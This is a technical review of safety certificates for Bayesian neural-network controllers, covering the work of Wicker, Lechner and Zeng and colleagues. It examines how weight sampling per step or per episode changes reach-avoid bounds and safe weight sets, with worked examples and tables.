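Suppose 60 per cent of the weight distribution sends a cell to regions with a bound of at least 0.9, another 30 per cent sends it to regions with a bound of at least 0.5, and the analysis can't determine where the last 10 per cent sends it. The weighted sum is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.69$. In a four-dimensional state space, multiplying this by $\eta^n = 0.99^4 \approx 0.961$ gives the cell a bound of about 0.66. The undetermined 10 per cent counts as failure, even if most of those weights would have succeeded.

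The noise factor compounds from step to step. In four dimensions, a cell that needs ten steps to reach the goal can't get a bound above $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$, however good the controller is. A larger $\eta$ would raise this ceiling, but it would also widen the noise box and make it harder for weights to qualify.

Nobody can compute the sets $H_i$ exactly for a neural network. Wicker and colleagues fill them from inside with a technique from earlier work on single predictions. There, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, bounded the probability that a network drawn from the weight distribution maps every point of an input set into the same output region. The steps for one cell are:

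1. Draw a weight vector $w'$ from the weight distribution and put a box around it, from $w' - \rho$ to $w' + \rho$ in every coordinate.
2. Push the cell, the range of actions that the controller takes in it, and the weight box through the network together, using interval arithmetic. A weight between 0.9 and 1.1 times an input between 2 and 3, for instance, lies between 1.8 and 3.3. The result is a box of states that contains every possible prediction.
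3. Keep the weight box if every cell that this box of states touches has a value of at least the threshold.
4. After many draws, make the accepted boxes disjoint, so that no weights count twice, and add up their probabilities.

The published pseudocode uses a single threshold, the highest value of $K_{k+1}$ in the neighbourhood of the cell. This choice is a rule of thumb, and a poor threshold weakens the bound without making it false.

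Because networks have so many weights, a weight box must be wide to hold most of the distribution. A network with six inputs, one hidden layer of 64 units and four outputs, about the size used for a sliding puck in the 2021 experiments, has 708 weights. If these are independent Gaussians, a box extending three standard deviations either side of every mean holds only about 15 per cent of the distribution, while four standard deviations gives 96 per cent. But wider boxes also give wider intervals, and eventually the predicted states spread over so many cells that the box fails the test. On a simulated car, Wicker and colleagues found that wider boxes and more samples both raised the bound, but they warn that too wide a box lowers it again. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoids much of this problem because each weight vector it samples has its own share of the probability.

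The main theorem is that $K_k(q) \le V_k(x)$ for every state $x$ in the cell $q$, as long as the weight sets do not overlap. So $K_0$ is a certified lower bound on the reach-avoid probability from any state in the starting cell, in the model with per-step sampling.

### The price of the grid

Dividing each of the $n$ state dimensions into $m$ intervals gives $m^n$ cells, and the algorithm must evaluate the sum up to $N m^n$ times. With ten intervals per dimension, a 12-dimensional state has a trillion cells. The 2023 experiments use a puck with two position and two velocity coordinates. One of the controllers is a table with $35 \times 35 \times 5 \times 5 = 30{,}625$ entries, and a grid of that size needs about 1.5 million evaluations for a horizon of 50 steps, each using many sampled weight vectors. Certification took about 6 hours on 90 logical processor cores, while training the model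 and the first controller took about 10 minutes.

For larger systems, Wicker and colleagues therefore certify a single step. In the 2021 paper they do this for a simulated car described by 25 dimensions, checking only whether the next action moves it away from the goal. In 2023 they go up to 48 dimensions and still obtain a bound of 0.5. Per-episode and per-step sampling are equivalent over one step, so these are the only bounds in the two papers that also hold automatically for a model with fixed weights. Multiplying several of them to cover a longer run would again assume that the weights are redrawn at every step.

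### How tight the bounds are

In 2021, Wicker and colleagues compared their bounds for three machines with success rates in simulation, each estimated from 100 trajectories. They took controllers from an existing planner, PETS, and retrained them to raise the certified bound, a step they call synthesis. The starting states were close to the goal.

| Machine and task | Simulated | Certified | Simulated, after synthesis | Certified, after synthesis |
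|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, open ground | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
| Car, zigzag of obstacles | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
| Hovercraft, open ground | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

Before synthesis, the bounds are 0.21 to 0.33 below the simulated success rates. After synthesis, the gap shrinks to about 0.03 for the puck and the hovercraft and to 0.145 for the car. The puck's simulated success rate also rises, because synthesis corrects the original controller, which sometimes pushed too weakly in one direction. Some of the remaining gap may be sampling error, since a system that succeeds 97 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 runs without a failure.

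One entry, the hovercraft's reported average bound of 0.971, seems inconsistent with the formula. The hovercraft's state has at least four dimensions, so with $\eta = 0.99$ no cell outside the goal can have a bound above 0.961. Perhaps the average includes cells inside the goal, or the experiments handled the noise differently.

The bounds can also be far too pessimistic in places. The 2021 algorithm gave a bound of 0 for some states directly behind an obstacle, even though simulated pucks reached the goal from them.

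For the 2023 version, Wicker and colleagues tested the puck on three obstacle layouts. Their synthesis now runs backwards with the recursion, trying 100 actions in each cell at each step and keeping the one with the highest estimated bound. (The printed theorem multiplies each weight set's probability by the upper threshold $v_i$, which would not give a lower bound. The pseudocode uses the lowest value within reach, so the theorem's $v_i$ looks like an indexing error.) They estimated the success rates from 500 trajectories and averaged the bounds over all cells, including those with a bound of zero.

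| Layout | Controller | Simulated success | Average bound | Share of cells with a bound above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | Learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
| One obstacle | Synthesised | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| Three obstacles | Learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 |
| Three obstacles | Synthesised | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 |
| Zigzag | Learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 |
| Zigzag | Synthesised | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 |

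Synthesis multiplied the average bound by 3.1 to 3.8. The paper's introduction mentions a factor of eight to nine, but none of these averages rose that much. The increase is strong evidence that a controller designed with the certificate in mind is much easier to certify. It is weaker evidence that such a controller is safer, because simulated success rose much less than the bounds did.

The choice of weight distribution also changes the certificate. For the learned controller on the first layout, a model fitted by variational inference gave an average bound of 0.399, compared with 0.212 for one fitted by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The variational model had 5 to 10 times less uncertainty, and Wicker and colleagues point out that variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty. An overconfident model can therefore produce a better certificate for the same controller and plant. After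 synthesis, the two averages were close, at 0.762 and 0.789.

The average bound fell as the network got deeper, from 0.811 with one hidden layer to 0.763 with two and 0.621 with three. Using more weight samples raised the three-layer bound to 0.867, at 1.5 times the running time. So the drop came mainly from loose intervals and too few samples, and is weak evidence about the deeper model's safety.

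### Where the proof needs fresh draws

The independence between steps enters the argument before any cells or boxes appear. To prove that the backward recursion gives the reach-avoid probability, Wicker and colleagues split the future at step $k+1$. The exact split is

$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid x_k = x) = \int \Pr(\text{success} \mid x_{k+1} = x',\, x_k = x)\; p(x' \mid x, \pi_k(x))\, dx'$$

for a state $x$ in the safe region. They then replace the first factor by $\Pr(\text{success} \mid x_{k+1} = x')$, which is $V_{k+1}(x')$. They attribute this line to Bayes' rule. The rules of conditional probability do justify the split, but dropping $x_k = x$ from the condition requires the Markov property. Fresh weights at every step provide it. With fixed weights, the move from $x$ to $x'$ is evidence about $w$, and $w$ also governs what happens next.

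The proof of the lower bound inherits this step. It begins by writing

$$\int V_{k+1}(x')\, p(x' \mid x, \pi_k(x))\, dx' = \int \left[ \int V_{k+1}(x')\, \mathcal{N}\big(x' \mid f^w(x,\pi_k(x)), \sigma^2 I\big)\, dx' \right] p(w)\, dw ,$$

where $V_{k+1}(x')$ does not depend on $w$, and where $p(w)$ is the original weight distribution at every step. The rest of the proof cuts off the noise, takes the worst case in each cell and adds up disjoint weight sets. None of that depends on the sampling scheme.

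In the corridor, the success probability that the recursion computes at position +10 includes a contribution from the half of the draws that step back towards the centre. A machine with fixed weights that has walked from 0 to +10 must have $w = +1$, so it never steps back. The recursion's exact answer is 0.976, and a certificate derived from it could be as high as that, but the machine with fixed weights succeeds with probability 0.

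A certificate computed under per-step sampling can be very close to 1 even if the system always fails when the weights stay fixed for the episode, as a contrived two-step example shows. Suppose there are 100 equally likely weight vectors and 100 intermediate cells. From the start, vector $i$ moves the system to cell $i$. From cell $i$, vector $i$ takes the system out of the safe region, and each of the other 99 takes it to the goal. Under per-step sampling, every intermediate cell has value 0.99, and so does the start. With fixed weights, each vector leads the system to the one cell where that vector fails, so the probability of success is 0. With a million vectors and cells, the certificate would be 0.999999 and the probability of success with fixed weights would still be 0.

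### The recursion for fixed weights

The repair is to keep $w$ in the value function. For a state in the safe region,

$$V_k(x, w) = \int V_{k+1}(x', w)\, \mathcal{N}\big(x' \mid f^w(x, \pi_k(x)),\, \sigma^2 I\big)\, dx' ,$$

with the values 1 in the goal and 0 outside both regions as before. Averaging $V_0(x_0, w)$ over $p(w)$ at the end gives $P_{\text{episode}}(x_0)$.

A grid over the enlarged state $(x, w)$ is infeasible. The puck model in the 2023 experiments has four state coordinates, but its 50 hidden units give it 554 weights.

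Solving the problem separately for each $w$ is much more practical, especially when the weight distribution is a finite list. For one network with fixed weights, a valid lower bound is

$$K^w_k(q) = \eta^n \min_{q'} K^w_{k+1}(q') ,$$

where $q'$ runs over all cells that the predicted box of states touches, and any part of the box outside the safe region and the goal counts as 0. The analyst runs this recursion once for each network on the list and averages the results for the starting cell. For a list of 500 networks, this takes 500 interval calculations per cell and step, as many as the per-step algorithm needs if it uses the whole list at every cell. So for a model fitted by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the extra computation is not a good reason to assume fresh draws.

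With a Gaussian weight distribution, the analyst can fix a box of weights for the episode instead of a single $w$. The bounds for disjoint boxes are then multiplied by the boxes' probabilities and added. But the intervals widen at each step as they pass through the network, so a box narrow enough for one prediction may be far too wide for fifty.

Designing the controller is also harder when the plant has fixed but unknown dynamics. Wicker and colleagues note that in their setting, a deterministic controller that uses only the current state and time is as good as any other. Their model redraws its weights at every step, so information about earlier states and actions doesn't help the controller. With fixed dynamics, a controller with memory can observe how the plant responded to earlier actions and adjust. Even without memory, one can no longer pick the best action cell by cell, because the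 best action in a cell depends on which weights could have brought the system there.

### Remark 1 and the paper it cites

Wicker and colleagues do not state in words in their 2021 paper that the weights change during a trajectory. A reader has to infer it from the definition of the one-step probability and from the statement that the states form a Markov process. The model's equation, $x_k = f^w(x_{k-1}, u_{k-1}) + v_k$, even seems to mean the opposite at first sight, because the noise $v_k$ has a time index and the weights do not.

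In Remark 1 of the 2023 version, Wicker and colleagues state explicitly that they sample the weights again at each time step rather than keeping them fixed during a trajectory. They left the remark unchanged in the final journal version of 2024. The remark is an improvement because readers can now tell exactly which probability the theorem concerns.

They also describe the practice as common in the literature, citing a 2017 conference paper by Depeweg and colleagues. That paper supports the remark only in part, because its derivation mixes the two readings. The line that averages over the weights at every step agrees with the remark, but the algorithm keeps one draw of the weights for each simulated run and redraws only the disturbance and the noise. An engineer who followed the citation to simulate such a model would therefore use per-episode sampling.

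The experiments in the cited paper also kept each draw of the weights throughout a simulated run. In one, a canoeist paddles as close as possible to a waterfall without going over, and the model learns the river from 2,500 random moves. The resulting controller averaged a reward of −2.37, close to the −2.34 of a reference method that the paper treats as an upper bound, whereas a controller based on a Gaussian process averaged −3.05. Another experiment used an industrial simulator with runs of 75 steps, long enough for the choice of sampling scheme to matter. Depeweg and colleagues did not repeat these experiments with weights redrawn at each step, so the results show that keeping a draw can work well but don't show whether it works better than redrawing.

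It is also unclear whether the simulated success rates in the tables above estimate $P_{\text{step}}$ or $P_{\text{episode}}$. Wicker and colleagues (2021) describe them as simulations of the model's equation, which under their definitions means redrawing the weights at every step, but they do not describe the simulation loop. According to the main text of the 2023 paper, the plotted trajectories come from the Bayesian model, but according to the caption for the synthesised controllers, they come from the real environment. For the puck, that environment is a fixed set of linear equations with no weights to draw. Both papers link to public code, which would settle the question for any simulation of the model by showing where the weights are sampled. If the program samples them inside the loop over time steps, the success rate estimates $P_{\text{step}}$, and its gap to the certificate measures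 how loose the bound is. If it samples them before the loop, the success rate estimates $P_{\text{episode}}$, and the gap also includes the difference between the two probabilities.

### One plant with one set of dynamics

A real puck's mass and friction are unknown but fixed, and for a plant like that the relevant probability is $P_{\text{episode}}$. The certificate instead bounds $P_{\text{step}}$, which applies to a plant whose dynamics are redrawn at random at every step.

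Redrawing the weights at every step also discards the useful distinction between randomness in the system and uncertainty about the model's parameters. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017) separates the two and proposes a criterion for choosing controllers that balances expected cost against each. Averaging over the weights at every step leaves only the total spread of the next state, and an analyst can't tell from it how much would persist from one step to the next.

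Real plants do change, through wear, temperature or a shifting load, but these changes usually last for many steps, so independent draws at every step describe them badly too. The theorem is correct for the model it assumes, and Wicker and colleagues say that their bounds are only as good as the weight distribution behind them. But a user with a real plant still has to know whether the model is close enough.

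The best reply is that the two probabilities can be close when the data have pinned the dynamics down well. Suppose that the plant has an unknown constant drift, with standard deviation $s$ per step, as well as ordinary noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If nothing corrects the errors, the variance of the position after $N$ steps is

$$N^2 s^2 + N\sigma^2 \;\text{ for a fixed drift,} \qquad N s^2 + N\sigma^2 \;\text{ for a redrawn one.}$$

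Redrawing therefore has little effect on the spread if $N s^2$ is small compared with $\sigma^2$. Over 50 steps, the true spread is only about 1 per cent wider than the redrawn model predicts when the drift uncertainty is one fiftieth of the noise, 22 per cent wider when it is one tenth, and five times as wide when the two are equal.

Feedback helps as well. If the controlled system keeps a fraction $a$ of its deviation from one step to the next, then the long-run spread due to a fixed drift is larger than that due to a redrawn one by a factor of

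$$\sqrt{\frac{1+a}{1-a}} .$$

This is about 6.2 for the slowly correcting system of Hewing and colleagues, where $a = 0.95$, but only 1.7 if the controller removes half of the deviation at every step. A per-step certificate could thus be a fair approximation for a plant with fixed dynamics if the model is well trained and the controller corrects quickly. It would still not be a certified lower bound, and the engineer has to check the approximation for each system, for instance by simulating the same controller with weights kept for the whole episode and with weights redrawn at every step.

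## Safe weight sets that hold whenever the weights are drawn

A user who doesn't know when a controller will draw its weights can ask for a stronger guarantee that no sequence of draws leads to an accident. This guarantee holds whether the controller draws weights once per episode, at every step or on any schedule in between. Lechner and colleagues showed how to obtain it for a Bayesian controller. Their plant has no noise, and it only has to stay out of a set of unsafe states forever, not reach a goal.

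They give two reasons for wanting certainty. A car that is safe with probability 99.9 per cent is not good enough if millions are on the road. And every simulation has to stop, so simulations can never show that a machine stays safe indefinitely.

### Cutting the weight distribution down to a box

A Gaussian weight can take arbitrarily extreme values, so some draws will produce dangerous actions. *Closed-loop Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks and Stochastic Control Systems* (Lechner, 2022) therefore calls Bayesian networks typically unsafe by default. A dangerous draw may be very unlikely, but under per-step sampling the controller takes that risk at every step. If, for example, the chance of a crash within the next hundred steps never falls below some fixed positive number, a controller that redraws forever is certain to crash eventually.

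Lechner and colleagues therefore discard extreme draws. If $\mu_i$ is the mean of the $i$-th weight, they allow only weight vectors in the box

$$W_\epsilon = \prod_i \,[\mu_i - \epsilon,\; \mu_i + \epsilon] .$$

The controller uses rejection sampling to keep its weights inside the box. It draws weights from the original distribution and redraws until they lie in the box. If the box is a safe weight set, meaning that the system stays safe as long as every draw comes from it, rejection sampling guarantees safety.

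Rejection also removes some of the randomness. A Gaussian weight keeps 88 per cent of its original standard deviation when cut off at two standard deviations, but only 28 per cent when cut off at half a standard deviation. Random weights are usually used to measure uncertainty, and a very narrow box makes them much less useful for that.

### An invariant for every weight in the box

To prove that a box is safe, Lechner and colleagues look for an invariant, here a set $\mathrm{Inv}$ of states with three properties:

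- It contains every starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- For every state $x$ in $\mathrm{Inv}$ and every weight vector $w$ in the box, the next state $f(x, \pi_w(x))$ is also in $\mathrm{Inv}$.

The corridor machine has no such set, because stepping right every time takes it from 0 to the wall.

The supplement to the paper contains the proof that an invariant is enough, which Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues give by induction. The machine starts in $\mathrm{Inv}$. If it is in $\mathrm{Inv}$ at step $t$, the controller acts with some weight vector $w_t$ from the box. By the third property,

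$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t, \pi_{w_t}(x_t)\big) \in \mathrm{Inv},$$

so the machine never leaves $\mathrm{Inv}$ and never reaches an unsafe state.

The proof indexes the weights by time but does not restrict how $w_t$ relates to earlier draws. The controller can use the same vector throughout, draw independently at every step, or hold each draw for ten steps. Even an adversary who observed the machine and chose the worst weights in the box at every step could not make it crash. The paper defines the controller as sampling an action from a distribution at each state, which suggests per-step sampling, but the same guarantee holds with one draw per episode.

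The safety guarantee also covers a controller that averages the outputs of several weight draws, if the network has a single output and every draw comes from the box. The output changes continuously with the weights, so the outputs that weights in the box can produce in a given state form an interval. The average lies in that interval, so some single weight vector in the box would have produced the same action.

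### The learner and the verifier

Finding $\mathrm{Inv}$ is the hard part. Lechner and colleagues represent it with a second neural network, $g$, whose weights are fixed, and a state $x$ is in $\mathrm{Inv}$ when $g(x) \ge 0$. Two programs then run alternately to find this set.

The learner trains $g$ as a classifier on sampled starting states, which should get non-negative values, and sampled unsafe states, which should get negative ones. The verifier then searches for a violation of the three properties. For the third, it looks for a state $x$ inside $\mathrm{Inv}$ and weights in the box that lead to a state $x'$ outside. If such a pair exists, it joins the training data, and the learner retrains $g$ with a penalty for including $x$ while leaving out $x'$. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation exists or when time runs out. (In the second case the pseudocode returns "Unsafe",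 but a failed search doesn't show that the box is unsafe.)

The verifier searches exhaustively. It rewrites the question as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The networks use rectified linear units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with 0, so one 0-or-1 variable per unit records which case applies.

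The weight box adds only linear constraints. If a hidden unit outputs $z \ge 0$ and the next weight lies between $\mu - \epsilon$ and $\mu + \epsilon$, their product lies between $(\mu - \epsilon)z$ and $(\mu + \epsilon)z$. The network's inputs can be negative, so the program splits each one into a positive and a negative part. This encoding is exact because each unit has its own weights and can reach any value between its limits, regardless of the values the other units take. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for a single pass through the network, the constraints have a solution exactly when some choice of weights in the box gives an unsafe output.

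They start with a small box and widen it until the proof fails, beginning each search from the last successful invariant.

### Boxes of up to two standard deviations

The experiments use controllers with 16 hidden units on three tasks. The first is to keep an unstable linear system with two state variables within 1.2 of zero in each coordinate, starting from within 0.6. The second is to keep a pendulum upright, with piecewise-linear functions replacing the usual sine. The third is to move an agent sideways to avoid an approaching intruder.

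According to the notes Lechner and colleagues published with their code, one controller for each task has random weights from the second layer on, with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$, and another has random weights in all layers, with $\sigma = 0.05$. The table gives the half-width of the largest box they could prove safe and the running time in seconds. A dash marks a failed search.

| Task | Random weights | No retraining | Retraining | Retraining, with simulated labels |
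|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | From layer 2 | – (3 s) | 1.5σ (569 s) | 2σ (760 s) |
| Linear system | All layers | 0.2σ (3 s) | 0.5σ (6 s) | 0.5σ (96 s) |
| Pendulum | From layer 2 | – (2 s) | 2σ (220 s) | 2σ (40 s) |
| Pendulum | All layers | – (2 s) | 0.2σ (1,729 s) | 1.5σ (877 s) |
| Collision avoidance | From layer 2 | – (2 s) | – | 2σ (154 s) |
| Collision avoidance | All layers | – (2 s) | – | 1.5σ (225 s) |

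Most of the improvement came from retraining on counterexamples. Without it, the learner's first candidate was a true invariant in only one of six cases, and that case had a very narrow box. For the last column, the initial training data also included random states from the whole state space, labelled by whether simulated runs from them had crashed. Only this version succeeded at collision avoidance. The simulations don't weaken the guarantee, because the verifier still has to prove the final invariant.

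The collision task hardly tests an infinite horizon, since the intruder starts five steps away and then passes. (The supplement puts the crash zone at the intruder's starting distance, which would make some starting states crashes already and rule out any invariant. The distance is presumably meant to be 0.)

These are small networks and plants, and Lechner and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed to check larger ones grows quickly. Noise in the plant would be a more basic obstacle. Gaussian noise, like that in the learned plant models of the last section, can push the state out of any bounded set, so no bounded invariant could exist. In the 2022 talk, Lechner listed combining a random controller with a random plant as future work.

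The paper also sketches a use in training but includes no experiment. A learning controller could explore by drawing weights from the box, and after every update the program would move the mean weights back into the box if they had left it. Exploration would then be safe whether or not the controller kept each draw for a whole episode.

### The price of surviving every switch

An invariant for the whole box has to survive any switching between the weight vectors in it. This is a stronger requirement than that each vector be safe when used alone. Suppose that two controllers turn the state $x$ into $A_1 x$ and $A_2 x$, where

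$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix} .$$

Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so either controller alone eventually brings the state to zero. From $(0, 1)$, repeated use of $A_1$ gives $(2, 0.5)$, $(2, 0.25)$, $(1.5, 0.125)$ and so on. But alternating between the two gives $(2, 0.5)$, $(1, 4.25)$, $(9, 2.125)$ and $(4.5, 19.06)$. The product

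$$A_1 A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 4.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{bmatrix}$$

has an eigenvalue of about 4.49, so the state grows by a factor of about 2.1 per step. *Polynomial Norms* (2017) gives an even starker version with zeros on the diagonals. There each matrix alone sends every state to zero within two steps, while the product has eigenvalue 4.

Even if a coin toss, rather than the worst possible schedule, picks $A_1$ or $A_2$ at every step, the state typically grows by a factor of about 1.3 per step. Averaging the two controllers' actions also gives an unstable system, since the matrix $(A_1 + A_2)/2$ has an eigenvalue of 1.5.

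To see what this costs in terms of a weight box, let a single weight $w$ control the switching. The plant halves both state variables and adds the action

$$u = \big(2\max(0, w x_2),\; 2\max(0, -w x_1)\big),$$

with both state variables non-negative. Setting $w = 1$ gives $A_1$ and $w = -1$ gives $A_2$. Suppose both variables start between 0 and 1 and must never exceed 3.

If $w$ stays fixed, neither variable exceeds the larger of 1 and $0.5 + 2|w|$, so the machine is safe for every $w$ between −1.25 and 1.25. If $w$ can change at every step, the largest safe box runs only from −0.375 to 0.375. Within that box no step increases the state's distance from zero, so the non-negative states within distance $\sqrt{2}$ of zero form an invariant. In any wider box, alternating between the two ends makes the state grow without limit. If $w$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the box for fixed weights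 contains 99 per cent of the weight distribution, while the box for changing weights contains only 55 per cent.

If safety must be certain, per-step sampling requires the smaller set of weights that remains safe under switching, because independent draws have a positive probability of following the worst schedule closely enough to cause a failure. Under per-episode sampling, the weights don't change within an episode, so a guarantee designed for that scheme could accept the larger set of weights that are safe when held fixed.

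Such a guarantee needs an invariant that depends on the weights. One set that is invariant under every fixed weight vector isn't enough, because it also stays invariant when the weights switch. *Maximal Positive Invariant Set Determination for Transient Stability Assessment in Power Systems* (2018) makes the corresponding point in continuous time, that the largest set invariant for every fixed value of a parameter also stays invariant when the parameter varies.

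The analyst has to find a separate set $\mathrm{Inv}_w$ for each weight vector, or for each of many small boxes. Each set must contain the starting states and exclude the unsafe ones, but it has to be closed only under its own weights. In the example, the set for $w = 1$ can stretch far along the first axis and the set for $w = -1$ far along the second. Switching weights mid-episode could leave the state outside the new set, but under per-episode sampling the weights don't switch. Lechner and colleagues didn't try this, so nobody knows how much wider their boxes could have been.

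Control theorists also study cases between fixed and freely changing parameters. *Parameter-Dependent Robust Control Invariant Sets for LPV Systems with Bounded Parameter-Variation Rate* (Mulagaleti, Mejari and Bemporad, 2023) computes invariant sets that depend on a measured parameter whose rate of change is bounded. Drawing the weights once per episode corresponds to a bound of zero.

Checking many switching schedules one by one cannot replace an invariant. The joint spectral radius of a set of matrices is the fastest long-run growth per step that any schedule can produce, and *Polynomial Norms* notes that no algorithm can decide in general whether it is at most 1, even for two matrices. In *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability*, Morris (2025) constructed a continuous-time system with four state variables that converges to zero under every repeating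 schedule but not under one that never exactly repeats, so even testing every repeating schedule can miss a failure to converge.

### Weights that move continuously

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers*, study a plant that evolves continuously,

$$\dot x = f(x, u), \qquad u(t) = \pi_{w(t)}\big(x(t)\big).$$

The weights follow a path $w(t)$ that must stay inside a set $W$ and be locally Lipschitz, meaning that its rate of change is bounded over any short stretch of time. $W$ is a safe weight set if the system is safe for every such path. The definition assigns no probabilities to the paths, and it covers per-episode sampling because constant paths are included.

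If the weights were redrawn independently at every instant, they would jump infinitely often in any interval, however short, and the differential equation would have no solution in the usual sense. In the limit of faster and faster redraws, the randomness averages out and leaves a deterministic system, as in the dodge task. When the weights follow a Lipschitz path, the equation has exactly one solution from each starting state.

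Zeng and colleagues first ask which actions are safe, and only then which weights produce those actions. They take the network whose weights are all at their means and fit a polynomial $p(x)$ to its output. Then they look for the largest $\gamma$ such that the system stays safe whenever the action lies in the band

$$p(x) - \gamma \;\le\; u \;\le\; p(x) + \gamma .$$

This band is the safe control set. Its safety proof uses a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that is non-negative at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one. $B$ must also increase over time wherever $B(x) = 0$, for every action in the band. The system would have to cross from $B \ge 0$ to $B < 0$ to reach an unsafe state, but it cannot cross because $B$ is rising at the border. The region $B \ge 0$ therefore serves as the invariant. Zeng and colleagues restrict $B$ to polynomials and search for one with sum-of-squares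 optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

To find the weights, their program collects small boxes around as many as 5,000 sampled weight vectors, much as Wicker and colleagues do for a single prediction. It differs in its test for accepting a box, which requires every network in the box to stay within $\gamma$ of $p(x)$ in every cell of the state domain.

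A union of small boxes can follow the shape of the safe region much more closely than one box around the mean. Zeng and colleagues compared both methods on the controllers that Lechner and colleagues had published. The table gives the half-width of each box around the mean and, in brackets, the share of the weight distribution it contains.

| Task | Random weights | Single box, 2021 method | Box around the mean, 2023 method | Union of all boxes, 2023 method |
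|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | From layer 2 | 2σ (0.45) | 2.0σ (0.45) | 0.93 |
| Linear system | All layers | 0.5σ (3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹) | 2.3σ (0.12) | 0.90 |
| Pendulum | From layer 2 | 2σ (0.45) | 2.4σ (0.76) | 0.96 |
| Pendulum | All layers | 1.5σ (9.0 × 10⁻⁷) | 2.4σ (0.20) | 0.82 |
| Collision avoidance | From layer 2 | 2σ (0.09) | 3.4σ (0.99) | 0.99 |
| Collision avoidance | All layers | 1.5σ (7.0 × 10⁻¹¹) | 3.0σ (0.71) | 0.95 |

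In the first row, the boxes around the mean are the same size, so the whole increase from 0.45 to 0.93 comes from using a union. The two methods are not exactly comparable, because the 2021 method works on a discrete-time plant and the 2023 method on a continuous-time one.

The extremely small probabilities have the same cause as for the weight boxes of the plant models: every weight has to land in its interval at once, and half a standard deviation either side of the mean holds only 38 per cent of one Gaussian weight. (The value of $3.6 \times 10^{-41}$ corresponds to 97 weights. The layer sizes in the 2021 supplement add up to only 65, which would give about $8 \times 10^{-28}$.)

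A controller that drew and tested whole weight vectors would never find one in such a box. If the weights are independent, it can draw and test each weight separately, which takes about 2.6 tries per weight. With a union of boxes, it has to test whole vectors, but this takes 1.2 tries on average if the union contains 82 per cent of the distribution.

On six nonlinear systems, the weight sets contained between 95 and 98 per cent of the distribution. The set for the largest system, a seven-variable model of chemical oscillations in slime-mould cells, had probability 0.95. These guarantees apply only while the system stays inside the chosen state domain, because the definition of safety does not cover what happens after it leaves.

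### Weights that jump at control updates

When a digital controller redraws its weights, they jump, and a path with jumps doesn't satisfy the definition of Zeng and colleagues. A very fast continuous path can't always approximate the jump either, because their weight sets are not connected and a continuous path can't get from one piece to another. Read literally, the theorem therefore covers per-episode sampling but not redraws at control updates.

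The safety argument extends to jumps in the weights, because it only needs the action to lie in the band. Suppose the weights jump finitely often in any finite time and always land in $W$. The state still moves continuously, since a jump in the action changes the state's velocity but not its position. Whenever $B$ is 0, the next action lies in the band whichever weights are active, so $B$ starts to rise and can't become negative. The same reasoning covers averaging the actions from several accepted draws, because their average also lies in the band.

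Zeng and colleagues come close to this argument when they drop the time dependence from their optimisation and require the barrier condition to hold for every fixed deviation from $p(x)$ up to $\gamma$. *Maximal Positive Invariant Set Determination for Transient Stability Assessment in Power Systems* states its guarantee for any bounded, measurable parameter path, including paths with jumps.

Holding the action between updates causes more trouble. Many digital controllers read the state, compute an action and hold it until the next update. Meanwhile the state moves, and the action may fall outside the band for the new state. If $p$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the state moves by at most $d$ between updates, the engineer can restore the guarantee by accepting only weights that keep the network within $\gamma - Ld$ of the polynomial. The published weight sets use the full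 $\gamma$, which leaves no such margin. A controller with fixed weights would have the same problem. Lechner and colleagues avoid it by letting the plant move in discrete steps, but their guarantee then does not cover the time between steps.

### From a weight set to a probability of safety

Now suppose that the controller doesn't reject any draws. Let $q$ be the probability that a draw from the original weight distribution lands in the safe weight set $W$. Under per-episode sampling the controller draws once, and if the draw is in $W$ the machine is safe forever. Under per-step sampling the proof applies only if all $N$ draws are in $W$. So

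$$\Pr(\text{safe for } N \text{ steps}) \;\ge\; \begin{cases} q & \text{with one draw per episode,} \\ q^N & \text{with a fresh draw at every step.} \end{cases}$$

For $q = 0.95$ and $N = 100$, the guarantee is 0.95 if the weights are drawn once per episode and about 0.006 if they are drawn at every step. A controller that redraws 50 times per second makes 100 draws in two seconds, and the weight set would have to contain 99.95 per cent of the distribution to guarantee 0.95 over that time. The guarantee depends on the number of draws, so holding each draw for ten steps raises it for 100 steps from 0.006 to $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$.

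The true probabilities don't have to follow the order of the two bounds, which is always the same. The bound $q^N$ is low because the proof counts any draw outside $W$ as a failure, even though a single bad action often does no harm. If the analyst could also show that, from any state in the invariant, at least half of the excluded draws keep the machine inside it, every step would succeed with probability at least 0.975, and the guarantee for 100 steps would rise to about 0.08. Backward recursion computes certified bounds by applying the same idea to each cell of the state space separately.

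The weight-set probabilities $q$ in the table are not probabilities of safety under per-step sampling. Lechner and colleagues report only the widths of their boxes. Zeng and colleagues calculated the probabilities of those boxes to measure how restrictive each weight set is. If the controller rejects draws outside $W$, the system is certain to be safe whether $q$ is 0.95 or 0.45, and $q$ is the fraction of the original distribution that remains. If the controller doesn't reject them, $q$ is a lower bound on the probability that an episode with a single draw is safe.

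When the weights are redrawn at every step, the chance of getting safely through a step in the middle of a run may be higher or lower than $q$. Draws outside $W$ can be harmless, which raises the chance, but an earlier draw outside $W$ may have taken the machine out of the invariant, where even a draw from $W$ does not guarantee safety.

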